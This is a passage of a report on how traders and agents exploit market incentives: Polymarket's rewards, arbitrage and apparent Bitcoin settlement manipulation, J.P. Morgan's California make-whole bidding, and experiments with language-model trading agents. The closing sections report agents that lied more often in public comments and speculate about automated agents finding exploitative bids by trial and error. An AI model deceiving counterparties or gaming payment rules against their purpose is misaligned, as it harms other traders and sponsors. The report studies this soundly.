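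Olas publishes the traders' average return on investment, accuracy and staking yield. These figures don't separate the profit traders made from the market creators' money from the profit they made from other traders who forecast badly. Profit from other traders' bad forecasts would be evidence of skill, but a simple bot with access to public odds could earn much of the profit that comes from the creators.

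Traders have another source of income that doesn't depend on correct predictions. An owner who stakes (locks up as a deposit) enough of the project's token, OLAS, earns rewards if the agent performs a required type of activity every day. The founder lists these rewards first among the reasons people run traders, and recommends them as a way to keep agents taking part "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable".

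Olas's staking reward pays for activity, unlike Hanson's subsidy, which pays traders for moving the price toward the truth. An agent that loses a little on every bet can still make money for its owner if the staking reward exceeds its losses, so a high number of transactions is weak evidence that the forecasts have any value. Rewarding activity still has a purpose, because new markets need traders and Olas could hardly improve its agents if nobody ran them.

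The contest paid some prizes for results instead. One sponsor, Kleros, offered about 5,000 dollars in its own token and ranked agents by their profit over two weeks. Its rules allowed it to exclude anyone who raised an agent's profit by using another account to lose money to that agent, as participants had done on Almanis.

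## Polymarket's liquidity rewards, settlement times and price gaps

Polymarket, the largest prediction market built on a blockchain, once used the same constant-product formula as Manifold. It switched to an order book in late 2022, so no formula sets an opening price there and no sponsor pays to have one corrected. Traders instead profited from inconsistent prices, collected rewards for offers that carried no real risk, and apparently moved the price of Bitcoin to win five-minute bets on it.

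### From an automated market maker to an order book

Polymarket's YES and NO shares work like Manifold's, except that a winning share pays one dollar. If one trader offers 60 cents for a YES share and another offers 40 cents for a NO share, Polymarket matches them and uses the combined dollar to create both shares. Offering to buy YES at 60 cents is therefore equivalent to offering to sell NO at 40 cents, so Polymarket keeps one list of offers for both. It matches offers on its own computers, then records the trades on Polygon, a low-cost blockchain, where anyone can see which account made them.

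In an order book, unlike in an AMM, people can trade only if somebody else has posted an offer. Polymarket therefore depends on market makers, who post offers to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. They can change their offers when news arrives, which an AMM's pool cannot do.

That made the old pools expensive for liquidity providers. Suppose someone put 100 YES and 100 NO shares, together worth 100 dollars, into a pool. As traders bought YES, the pool would lose YES shares and gain NO shares. By the time YES reached 99 cents, it would hold about 10 YES and 995 NO shares. If the event then happened, the provider would get about 10 dollars plus fees, compared with 100 dollars from keeping the original shares.

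*Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets* (Singh, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared liquidity providers' results under Polymarket's automated market maker (AMM) and its order book. Of about 2,000 AMM providers, 26 percent earned more in fees than they lost by providing liquidity instead of holding their shares. The provider with the highest fee income collected about $131,000 in fees and lost about $489,000. Under the order book, 76 percent of 787 market makers made a profit, even without Polymarket's rewards.

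The order book was probably better for providers, but these figures overstate the difference. Singh counted an account as a market maker only if it had bought and sold repeatedly and been active in at least five markets, which leaves out most casual participants. Singh also valued each market maker's leftover shares at the last price that maker had traded at, so a maker holding shares that later became worthless could still count as profitable.

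### What the liquidity rewards pay for

Polymarket pays rewards for offers that are waiting in the order book, whether or not anybody accepts them. An offer counts if it is large enough and close enough to the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, typically within 3 cents. Larger offers and offers nearer the midpoint score higher, and so do traders who post on both sides. Polymarket records the scores at regular intervals and divides each market's reward budget in proportion:

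reward = budget × (trader's score / everyone's scores)

A trader with 5 percent of the total score in a market with a $1,000 budget would get $50. According to Singh, the program paid out about $9.3 million to more than 46,000 addresses from November 2023 to July 2025. One address received over $1 million.

Paying for offers that nobody accepts is reasonable, because the offers show other people the price at which they could trade. Whoever posts them also takes a risk, since a faster trader may accept an offer after news has made it a bad deal for the person who posted it. If an account can post offers without taking that risk, Polymarket gets nothing for the rewards it pays.

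Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, found accounts that the scoring had credited for offers that were useless to other traders. One collected $4,425.88 in rewards without completing a trade. In total, they traced about $13,400 in rewards to 1,567 addresses involved in the same kind of abuse, a tiny sum for a program of this size.

Polymarket responded with two upgrades. On 28 April 2026 it replaced its exchange software, but abuse surged the following week. On 4 May it began moving traders to a new kind of wallet, and it also blacklisted accounts that were still active. Shen and colleagues, who had reported their evidence to the company, say the upgrades reduced the problem without removing its cause. Both upgrades changed how Polymarket completes trades but left its scoring of offers unchanged.

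### Prices that do not add up to a dollar

In a market on which of three candidates will win, exactly one of the three YES shares will pay a dollar. But each candidate has a separate order book, so the three prices don't have to add up to a dollar. If the YES shares cost 30, 40 and 25 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents and is sure to get a dollar back. If they add up to more than a dollar, the trader can profit by buying the NO shares instead.

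In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) searched for trades that profited from price gaps in 17,218 yes-or-no questions that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They took 86 million bids from the blockchain and grouped each account's trades within a window of about an hour. If an account had bought shares covering every outcome for less than their guaranteed payout, they counted the difference as profit.

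The total was $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from trading the YES and NO shares of a single question, and about $29 million from combinations of outcomes, such as the three candidates. Other traders, not Polymarket, lost this money by selling shares too cheaply or paying too much for them.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) arrived at a far smaller figure in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*. They left out trades in the YES and NO shares of a single question because both belong to the same list of offers. They compared the two sides of that list for a week in May 2026, using more than 308 million messages from Polymarket's data feed, and found 20 mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the feed. A trader could hardly ever have bought both shares at the same moment for less than a dollar, so most of the $10.6 million probably came from buying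 them at different times.

For combinations of outcomes, Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if they could see how the trader had secured it. Some traders bought a complete set within ten minutes, which guarantees a payment once the result is known. Others used Polymarket's converter. In an election with candidates A, B and C, a NO share on A and a NO share on B together pay 1 dollar if A or B wins and 2 dollars if C wins. One dollar in cash plus a YES share on C pays the same, so the converter lets traders swap the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share. If the NO shares cost 1.25 dollars together and the YES share sells for 30 cents, the trader makes 5 cents without waiting for the election.

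Under these rules, the profit for the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied was $291,424, less than 1 percent of the earlier total. For all markets listed up to the end of 2025, the profit was $1.12 million, and 97 percent of that involved the converter. This total excludes $381,748 that three addresses made within seven minutes in December 2025, which looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage.

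The smaller number is probably too low for all arbitrage, since it excludes anyone who put a set together more slowly. The larger one, $40 million, is a poor estimate of what traders could take without risk, because it includes a good deal of ordinary market making. A market maker who buys YES at 48 cents and NO at 50 cents half an hour later earns 2 cents for providing a service, and takes a risk in between. The account ranked third for arbitrage profit in the 2025 study, with about $1.09 million, also received the most liquidity rewards in Singh's data. Three others in the top ten are among the seven most profitable market makers in the thesis.

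Arbitrage is easier to defend on Polymarket than in a Uniswap pool, because no formula forces liquidity providers to keep selling at the wrong price. It also seems to close price gaps. According to Shen and colleagues, research by Tsang and Yang on the 2024 presidential election market found that gaps lasted for hours at first but less than a minute as the market matured. The typical profit on a conversion also fell, from about a dollar in mid-2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026. Competition among arbitrageurs could explain that drop, though the mix of markets also changed.

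However, prices that add up to a dollar can still be wrong. If arbitrage moves the three candidates from 30, 40 and 25 cents to 32, 42 and 26, the implied probabilities are consistent, but the second candidate may have a 60 percent chance of winning. Correcting that candidate's price takes somebody who knows about the election.

Polymarket's design also affects which gaps traders close. Its converter turns NO shares into YES shares, but not the reverse. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable gaps in the direction the converter supports and 2,098 in the other direction. Their prototype converts both ways, which would let traders cash in the remaining gaps at once instead of waiting for a result. Trading fees can also leave gaps open, because gaps smaller than the fees are not worth closing. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the 2025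 study, but the 2026 calculations deduct them.

### Five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of five minutes as at the start. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Bettors can influence the price of Bitcoin by trading it, whereas they can seldom influence an election or a basketball game. The contract originally settled on the price at a single moment, as calculated by the data service Chainlink from many exchanges.

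*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a paper from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looks for signs that traders were exploiting this. It covers 16,073 of these contracts, from the launch to 8 April. It compares Bitcoin trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period with trading earlier in the period, both before and after the launch.

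One-sided buying or selling in those ten seconds rose by about 50 percent once the contract existed. Six percent of contracts were still close to even odds, so a small push could decide the result. The late burst of trading was almost four times as large in these contracts as in the others. Within the next ten seconds, the price reversed about a quarter of its last move in the close contracts and a tenth in the rest, whereas a move caused by news would have lasted longer.

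In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Moving Bitcoin's price could still make sense for such small bets. The price typically changed by less than 0.07 percent over the whole five minutes, so a very small move at the end was enough to decide a close contract.

Dai and colleagues classified about 1,600 periods as manipulated, the 10 percent with the most unusual late bursts of trading. A side with odds of at least 90 percent ten seconds before the end lost 1 percent of the time in normal periods and 34 percent of the time when a burst went against it. This doesn't prove intent, because any large late trade, honest or not, will change the outcome of some bets.

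Market makers who had sold contracts might also have been buying Bitcoin to offset their risk. The paper argues that they would have bought gradually, as the risk built up, and that a contract with a near-certain result leaves little risk to offset. These are good reasons to doubt that hedging explains all the bursts, but it could still explain those in the close contracts.

### Who won and who lost

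According to the paper, 821 of about 243,000 accounts together made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. In SMU's own summary of the research, only about $1.28 million passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. The paper first appeared in June and the current version is from November, so the two figures may come from different versions of the analysis.

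The $8.2 million figure is somewhat uncertain because Dai and colleagues identified manipulators by their profits in these periods, without direct evidence of intent. This method also picks out traders who were merely lucky. One trader's gain is another's loss, so removing the winners guarantees that the remaining traders show a loss overall. The 821 accounts broke even in normal periods, which is consistent with both manipulators who had no other skill and lucky bettors.

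The ordinary traders' losses average roughly $30 per account. A bettor who lost in the last few seconds could not easily tell a price push from bad luck. The paper cites several other 2026 studies that found the same wider pattern, in which a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the gains on prediction markets, mostly from retail customers.

### Why the study blames the contract

The paper includes a model of how a contract's length affects manipulation. A last-minute push can change the result only if earlier orders have left the price near its starting point. Suppose that a share π of Bitcoin orders comes from traders who know which way the price should go, and that the rest are random. After an even number of orders, *n*, the chance that purchases and sales exactly balance is

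C(*n*, *n*/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(*n*/2)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 40 percent, the chance is 42 percent after two orders, 10 percent after ten and 3 percent after twenty. A longer contract gives other traders time to move the price so far that a push no longer matters.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract fits the model. It had the same settlement rule, but one-sided trading in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7 percent, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

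The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Polymarket announced this change on 30 July, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. From 14 August the five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, after a week of using a 30-second average. A push that lasts ten seconds now moves the settlement price by a sixth as much as it did before the change.

The late bursts and reversals largely disappeared. Bursts that still went against the favorite won no more often than in normal periods, and Dai and colleagues saw no sign that traders were spreading their pushes over the whole minute. Their profit test, applied to the 79 days before the change, identified 921 accounts with gains of $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because some of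 the earlier gains were luck.

The disappearance of the bursts is better evidence because the settlement rule changed while the asset and contract length stayed the same. Averaging also gives market makers less risk to offset in the last seconds, so the change doesn't show who caused the bursts, but it does support the paper's view that the contract's design encouraged them. US law already requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the exchange company CME settles its hourly contracts on averages over the last 30 seconds or the last minute.

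### Bots, people and language models

The blockchain shows what each account did, but not who owns it or what software, if any, runs it. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the largest arbitrage accounts as "bot-like" because they made so many bids. The most profitable account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions in a year, or about 11 a day, which a dedicated person could manage. Two others in the top ten made only about 200 transactions each.

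Timing is a stronger sign of automation. Many traders who used Polymarket's converter had bought the shares less than ten seconds earlier. Singh found about 30,000 cases under the old AMM in which someone added liquidity and withdrew all of it within five minutes, often to collect a share of the fee on somebody else's trade. These earned a total of about $15,000, or 50 cents each, which would hardly be worth a person's time. The bursts of Bitcoin trading came in the last ten seconds of periods that ended every five minutes around the clock, and the largest were disproportionately common at night and on weekends. That pattern is consistent with automation, although Bitcoin's price is also easier to move when few people are trading.

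None of this shows that a language-model agent was involved, since adding up three prices or watching a clock takes only a few lines of ordinary code. A language model would be more useful for spotting separate markets whose answers depend on each other, such as who will win an election and by how much. Saguillo and colleagues used one for this on 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. The model and an automatic check picked out 374 pairs, but only 13 survived a manual review. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but there was little to find. Traders had made only about $95,000 from those 13 pairs.

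## J.P. Morgan and the guaranteed payments to California power plants

In July 2013 J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy Corporation, a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, agreed to pay $410 million over bids in California's electricity market. The bids, which people designed, had collected a payment meant to protect power plants from losses. The case left a much fuller record than Polymarket's blockchain, including internal spreadsheets and phone calls. The facts come mainly from the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States.

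### Why grid operators guarantee a plant's costs

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a nonprofit, runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Plants submit their prices a day ahead, and CAISO's software picks the cheapest combination that meets demand. A second market adjusts the plan on the day itself.

A gas plant has to start up and then run at some minimum level, which costs money whatever the price of electricity. Its operator therefore submits one price for starting, one for running at the minimum and one for each further megawatt-hour. The software uses all three prices to pick plants, but only the last can set the market price, so a plant can be part of the cheapest combination and still lose money at the market price. If a plant charges $5,000 for its minimum output of 50 megawatt-hours, or $100 each, and the market price is $30, CAISO pays it the remaining $70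 for each megawatt-hour.

This is a make-whole payment, which CAISO calls bid cost recovery. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that without this payment, plants would probably add their fixed costs to their energy prices, and the market price would no longer reflect the cost of one more megawatt-hour. Plants also change their output slowly, so a plant that CAISO needs in the evening may have to run at a loss for hours beforehand.

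The guarantee covers the costs a plant bids, which can be higher than its actual costs. CAISO let plants register a minimum running cost of up to twice its own estimate, to allow for expenses the estimate might miss. An owner who registered an inflated cost could profit whenever the software picked the plant, even if the market price was far too low to cover the plant's costs.

### How J.P. Morgan's plants collected the payment

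When J.P. Morgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the rights to several gas plants in Southern California, built in the 1950s and 1960s. Running them usually cost more than the market price of $30 to $35, and J.P. Morgan owed $170 million a year in rent for them until 2018. In January 2010 it began renting two other units at Huntington Beach to gain experience before it took control of the first of these plants. CAISO seldom called on the two units, and they lost money for eight months.

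In September 2010 J.P. Morgan changed its bids. For one unit it registered the highest minimum cost allowed, $8,199 an hour for 91 megawatt-hours, or about $90 per megawatt-hour. For any energy above that it bid the lowest price allowed, -$30 per megawatt-hour, in effect offering to pay CAISO to take the electricity. At the unit's full output of about 225 megawatts, the average price was about $19 per megawatt-hour, so the software scheduled a plant that was normally too expensive.

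On the day itself, J.P. Morgan bid slightly above the expected market price to buy back the energy above the minimum. CAISO then often told the unit to run at its minimum, which exposed a flaw in the payment formula. CAISO was supposed to subtract a plant's market revenue from its costs, but it first multiplied that revenue by the share of scheduled energy that the plant had delivered:

(energy delivered − minimum) / (energy scheduled − minimum)

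FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) gives the example of a plant with a minimum output of 100 megawatts and a schedule of 400. If the plant runs at 100, it delivers none of the 300 megawatts scheduled above its minimum, so its share is zero. When the share was zero, CAISO ignored the plant's market revenue and paid its full minimum cost as well. A zero share also canceled most of the effect of the negative bids, which would otherwise have reduced the payment.

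The formula came from two precautions. In 2006, FERC told CAISO not to pay plants for energy they failed to deliver. CAISO later applied the same principle to revenue, because tests suggested that counting revenue from all scheduled energy could leave some plants underpaid. Neither decision accounted for a plant that deliberately sold energy a day ahead and then bought it back.

On 22 September 2010, one Huntington Beach unit lost $34,605 at market prices, but a make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months the two units earned $21.9 million in the market, spent $29.5 million on gas and other running costs, and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments, leaving a profit of $27 million before rent. Electricity buyers in California and exporters paid for the make-whole payments through a charge that CAISO spreads across the market.

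In October 2010, J.P. Morgan staff sent executives a spreadsheet with a "blue sky" estimate that the plants could make $1.5 to $2.0 billion through 2018 if such results continued. The spreadsheet did not describe the bidding strategy.

### Three repairs in seventeen months

CAISO noticed the rising payments in January 2011, about four months after the new bids began. Monthly payments had previously been between $5 million and $11 million, but they reached $16 million in December and passed $20 million in January. CAISO paid $132 million from August to February and attributed about $57 million of it to this way of bidding. That $57 million was small in a $9 billion market, which may be why nobody noticed sooner.

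| Bids began | Repair took effect | FERC approved it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | 26 March 2011 | 4 May 2011 | Count revenue from all scheduled energy when a plant runs below its schedule |
| April 2011 | 23 June 2011 | 19 August 2011 | Count negative bids in full and stop covering losses from certain changes in output |
| March 2012 at the earliest | 29 August 2012 | 26 October 2012 | Limit what plants can charge when CAISO orders them to run faster |

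FERC normally requires 60 days' notice of a rule change. Each time, it waived this requirement and let the change apply from the day after CAISO's filing was complete, so nobody could keep collecting the payments under the old rules while FERC deliberated.

According to CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011), the bids stopped for about ten days after the first filing, then returned in a modified form that relied on the software planning each day separately. J.P. Morgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of one day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. Because its plants could not slow down at once, CAISO paid $999 for electricity they produced after midnight, when the market price was about $12. From 1 April to 18 June, J.P. Morgan received about $26 million in make-whole payments.

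The second fix, a rule on changes in output, was narrow. CAISO tested it on data from 2010, before anyone had bid this way, and found that it would have reduced payments to only nine units, by a total of $88,000, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011).

CAISO also closed a gap that it said it had not yet seen anyone use. A plant could commit to running at certain hours whatever the price, and charge a high price for the hours in between, when it did not have time to lower its output and raise it again. FERC's 2013 order shows that J.P. Morgan had done this in January 2011. CAISO's monitors missed it for five months while they were investigating the company's other bids.

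From July 2011, J.P. Morgan based its bids on its costs, but in March 2012 it returned to strategies similar to its earlier ones. In one, it raised a plant's price from below $50 to $1,000 after CAISO gave notice that it would need the plant. CAISO's rules allowed such changes until 75 minutes before the hour.

By then CAISO had some power to limit such prices. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) says these limits avoided $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it for J.P. Morgan's plants. That is more than the company later repaid, though it might have bid differently without the limits.

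The formula also overpaid sellers because CAISO had applied it wrongly to plants' minimum output. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes FERC's decision to let CAISO reclaim about $52 million in overpayments since April 2009. About $35 million of this had gone to J.P. Morgan. The other sellers had presumably received their $17 million without trying to exploit anything.

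### What J.P. Morgan paid and what it admitted

FERC's enforcement staff investigated twelve strategies used between September 2010 and November 2012, nine in California and three in the Midwest. The Midwest strategies were much less successful. In October 2010 J.P. Morgan learned that MISO, the region's grid operator, had scheduled the bank's Michigan plant for the last four hours of the next day. The bank then raised the plant's stated minimum running time for the following day from 4 hours to 20 and raised its prices. These changes would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a MISO employee intervened. Another attempt lost $139,000 in a day because MISO's software blocked the make-whole payments.

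Under the $410 million settlement, J.P. Morgan paid a $285 million penalty to the US Treasury and $125 million in alleged unjust profits and interest. Of that $125 million, $124 million went to California and $1 million to the Midwest, for the benefit of current electricity customers. The bank also gave up claims to further payments and agreed to report on its compliance for three years.

The company admitted the facts in the agreement, including that it made the bids and received the payments, that its staff knew the formula, and that its bids took the effect of a zero into account. It neither admitted nor denied that these facts were violations, so it did not admit that the bids were fraudulent or that the 20-hour running time broke MISO's tariff, the market's official rulebook. However, the agreed facts include an email in which its compliance staff wrote that the company had violated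 the tariff.

FERC's enforcement staff made the finding of manipulation, and the commissioners approved the settlement without deciding a contested case. King & Spalding's *Barclays and JP Morgan Subject to Penalties and Disgorgement of Profits* (2013) contrasts this with FERC's order against Barclays, which contained formal findings. The order against J.P. Morgan therefore explains how FERC interprets the law, but FERC did not have to defend that interpretation against a defendant's arguments.

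### Can a permitted bid be manipulation?

Except for the running time in Michigan, J.P. Morgan's bids mostly followed the written rules but defeated the rules' purpose, much as in specification gaming. CAISO's first filing described the high minimum cost and the negative bid as "permitted under the ISO tariff market rules". The agreement notes that prices for energy above the minimum did not have to match a plant's costs.

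FERC's authority comes from a 2005 law that Congress passed after the energy company Enron had exploited California's market. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006) put the law into effect with a rule modeled on the one against securities fraud. To prove a violation, FERC must show three things:

- a fraudulent scheme, a material falsehood or omission, or a course of business that operates as a fraud (an omission counts only if there was a duty to speak);
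- the required state of mind, which can include recklessness, according to Oil & Gas Financial Journal's *FERC considers penalties for ‘market manipulation’*;
- a connection with buying or selling electricity under FERC's jurisdiction.

FERC can find manipulation without showing that a company broke a specific market rule. It argues that no list of banned acts could be complete, and that a regulator limited to such a list could punish only "last year's misconduct".

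FERC's staff concluded that J.P. Morgan deceived through its conduct, because its bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. The bids lost money at market prices and made sense only because of payments outside the market. They also displaced other plants and changed prices, and the grid operators got nothing for the extra money they paid. FERC cites a securities case in which someone made sham trades to earn a payment for high trading volume, although no specific rule prohibited such trades. Collecting Polymarket's liquidity rewards with useless offers raises a similar question.

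But it is not obvious who was deceived. A bid is an offer to trade at a price, not a statement about costs, and the software did what its designers intended. FERC's best answer is that J.P. Morgan offered energy it intended to buy back. Generators also buy energy back for ordinary reasons, so FERC's argument depends on proving J.P. Morgan's intent. The phone calls help FERC's case. When CAISO's market monitor asked about the bids in March and April 2011, J.P. Morgan's staff said they wanted CAISO to pick the plants and were responding to the market on the day, but did not mention make-whole payments.

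Another objection is that traders could not have known which bids counted as manipulation. An earlier FERC rule had banned certain actions "without a legitimate business purpose". *FERC Jettisons Legitimate Business Purposes* (Giberson 2006) notes that FERC dropped the phrase after opponents challenged it in court as too vague. Yet the case against J.P. Morgan again depended largely on the purpose of its bids. In *Ferc targets power market gaming with JP Morgan fine*, compliance specialists and former FERC officials said that exploiting flaws in a market's design might previously have been considered legal. Even the Northern California Power Agency, which wanted consequences for exploiting the rules at customers' expense, was unsure in 2011 whether the first strategy was manipulation.

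This objection is strong for the 2010 bids but much weaker for the 2012 bids, because by then CAISO had publicly called the earlier bids exploitation and FERC had ordered a formal investigation.

J.P. Morgan, the power producers Calpine and NRG, and the Western Power Trading Forum also blamed CAISO. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Ordering a Non-Public Formal Investigation* (2012), they argued that CAISO had left important physical limits out of its software and then made up for this by manually ordering plants to run. NRG expected further emergency filings until CAISO fixed the causes. J.P. Morgan added that its bids were economically rational and that the rules expressly allowed late price changes.

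FERC approved the repair but partly agreed with the critics. It had intended manual orders for rare emergencies, suspected that CAISO was using them too widely, and required CAISO to report within a year on how it would reduce them. Exploiting a badly designed rule may or may not be fraud, but the first repair took effect less than seven months after the bids began, while the penalty took almost three years.

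FERC's approach would be harder to apply to an automated agent that discovered such bids by trial and error. According to FERC, J.P. Morgan's staff also learned by testing bids and watching how the software responded, but their spreadsheets and emails showed what they knew. A program might leave no comparable evidence of intent. An owner who saw that the profits came from make-whole payments and kept the program running might still count as reckless, although the 2013 settlement did not address that situation.

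## Experiments with language-model agents in designed markets

J.P. Morgan's staff worked out how CAISO's payment formula treated a plant running at minimum output, then wrote bids to profit from it. Trading records seldom show whether a language-model agent could do the same, because a blockchain account doesn't reveal what software controls it. Researchers who build their own markets know which model controls each trader and can change one rule at a time. In some of their experiments, agents captured nearly all the profit available from a badly set opening price. In others, they lost money to the market's sponsor or bought from whichever seller answered first.

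### Opening prices and private clues

The largest of these experiments is by Galanis, who used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. In each market, three agents took turns trading a share that paid £1 if an invented company's quarterly profits exceeded a million. Every agent started with £1,000 and knew one or two of three clues, such as whether sales in a particular country would exceed a million. The three clues together gave the answer. Before each turn the software showed the agent how far purchases of various sizes would move the price, so the test didn't depend on the model's arithmetic.

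The first wave, in January 2026, covered 1,772 markets and eight models, mostly small or cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The share opened at 30, 50 or 70 pence. Under the scoring rule, traders who pushed a winning share to £1 would together make about £36 if it opened at 70 pence and about £120 if it opened at 30 pence.

The agents made roughly the profit the formula predicts. For the easiest type of market, the table shows how far each trader's profit differed from the average over the three opening prices.

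| Opening price of the winning share | Formula's prediction | Estimate from the markets |
|---|---|---|
| 70 pence | −£13 | −£11 |
| 50 pence | −£2 | −£4 |
| 30 pence | +£15 | +£15 |

The estimates have margins of error of several pounds, but the pattern is clear. An agent could collect this money without any insight into the market's design, just by trading until the price matched its own estimate.

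Even so, the average trader lost £46 in the first wave. If everyone had traded correctly, each would have made £25. Traders' losses go to the sponsor, so the sponsor took in about £138 per market instead of paying about £75 for the right answer. Most of the losses came from a minority of markets in which the agents spent heavily on the wrong answer. In the median market, the winning share ended at 91 pence, which means that the traders together made a profit.

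Of the eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made money on average. It also had the highest score on a general index of model ability, where the eight ranged from 7 to 46 points. Galanis estimates that an agent whose model scored one point higher made about £10 more if its rivals stayed the same. About £7 of that came from the two rivals and £3 from the sponsor's subsidy.

### Harder markets and stronger models

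Galanis used four types of market, which differed in how much an agent had to infer from other agents' trades. In the easiest type, each agent knows one of three clues, and the share pays out if at least two of the clues are yes. An agent whose clue is yes should move the price to 75 pence, and the next agent can infer the clue from that price.

In the hardest type, the share pays only if exactly two clues are yes, and each agent sees two of the three clues. All three are in fact yes, so the share is worthless, but an agent who sees two yeses can only put the chance of a payout at 50 percent. The last agent can still work out the answer. If the clue it can't see were a no, the second agent, who can see that clue, would have known from the first agent's trade that exactly two clues were yes, and would have pushed the price to £1. Since the price stayed at 50 pence, the hidden clue must be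 a yes.

Most people manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning in laboratory games. The models did no better, and the median market of the hardest type ended at 50 pence, a useless price. Each trader also made about £99 less in the hardest type of market than in the easiest.

This was the only type of market in which the opening price affected the accuracy of the final price. Oddly, markets that opened closer to the truth ended further from it on average. A minority of markets with very large errors produced this result, and it did not appear in the median market, so it is weak evidence that a good opening price makes the final price less accurate.

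In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the best models available. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 10 pence of the correct price.

| Type of market | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

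In the hardest type, about two-thirds of the April markets ended near 50 pence. Only 10 percent ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 30 percent across all the January teams. When a market opens and closes at 50 pence, the sponsor pays nothing but also learns nothing from the price. The newer models had largely stopped giving money away in these markets, but they were still not earning the subsidy.

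The hardest type of market, though, is a poor test of how well agents can profit from default settings. An arbitrage bot that compares prices in a Uniswap pool with those on Binance doesn't have to guess what anyone else knows, and neither does a bot that uses bookmakers' odds to trade on Manifold. The easier markets are more like these cases, and the April models did well in them. Developers have since released stronger models.

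### Signs that the agents did not plan ahead

J.P. Morgan's strategy had at least two steps, because it sold electricity a day ahead to buy it back later. To test whether agents could carry out such a plan, Galanis told some to maximize profit over all rounds and others to consider only the current round. The difference in instructions had no measurable effect on price accuracy or the agents' profits.

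The agents' comments suggest a reason. In half of the market designs, agents could post public comments. An agent could lose money by revealing its clue while it still had trades to make, but after its last trade the clue was worthless to it. The agents did hide information, with private notes averaging 84 words and public comments 40. But they were most likely to reveal their clues in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible market lengths mentioned in their instructions, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. The first two traders were hardly more open on their own last turns, when sharing their clues could no longer lose them money.

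That looks more like a reaction to the round numbers than a plan. Only the third trader acts in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern might also reflect that trader's position in the order. Neither explanation suggests that an agent was working backward from its own last trade.

In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the same models received a summary of the first wave's results. Neither prices nor profits improved, but the agents withheld more in their comments and lied more often, according to Gemini 3 Flash, which Galanis used as the judge. The summary had included the statement that comments made no difference to the market's accuracy.

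Each type of market also had a single, fixed correct answer, so a model that tended to buy would appear to reason well in one type and badly in another. The weaker models drifted toward 75 pence in both harder types, although the share was worth £1 in one and nothing in the other. The experiment gave each agent the rules, the private clues and a table of price effects. It therefore shows how agents use a setting they have been given, but not whether they would look for one themselves.

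### Paying for reports or for evidence

In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, paying a monitor for every report nearly tripled the number of wrongly settled contracts. They say this follows largely from how the simulation works, so it is not evidence that language-model agents would exploit such a rule.

The simulation's overall score barely reflected the problem. The score adds points for prices that are more accurate than the starting estimates and subtracts half a point for each wrongly settled contract. When the sponsor switched to paying only for new evidence, the score rose from 2.62 to 2.71. Wrong settlements fell by about 1.4 per world, which alone would have added about 0.7 points, so less informative prices must have offset most of that gain. A sponsor who watched only the overall score might not have noticed the extra wrong settlements under the old rule.

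Chen and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Each of their worlds has up to 60 contracts and lasts 12 days. Twenty people trade through agents, half of which are strong and half weak, and ten slower traders act for themselves. The sponsor divides its budget between monitoring, subsidies for trading and checks on outcomes.

They compared two ways of choosing the market's settings. In the first, each part of the market pursued its own goal. The market maker minimized its losses, for example, and the exchange maximized its trading volume. In the second, they tuned all the settings together for the overall score. Joint tuning raised the score by 79 percent, from 2.62 to 4.69, and scored higher in 37 of 40 worlds.

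The benefit of setting the monitoring and checking budgets together fell from 3.0 points to slightly below zero as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. The researchers had expected it to rise, because they thought good evidence would reduce the need to check outcomes. The reviewer benefited from whatever evidence arrived, even when its budget assumed there would be none.

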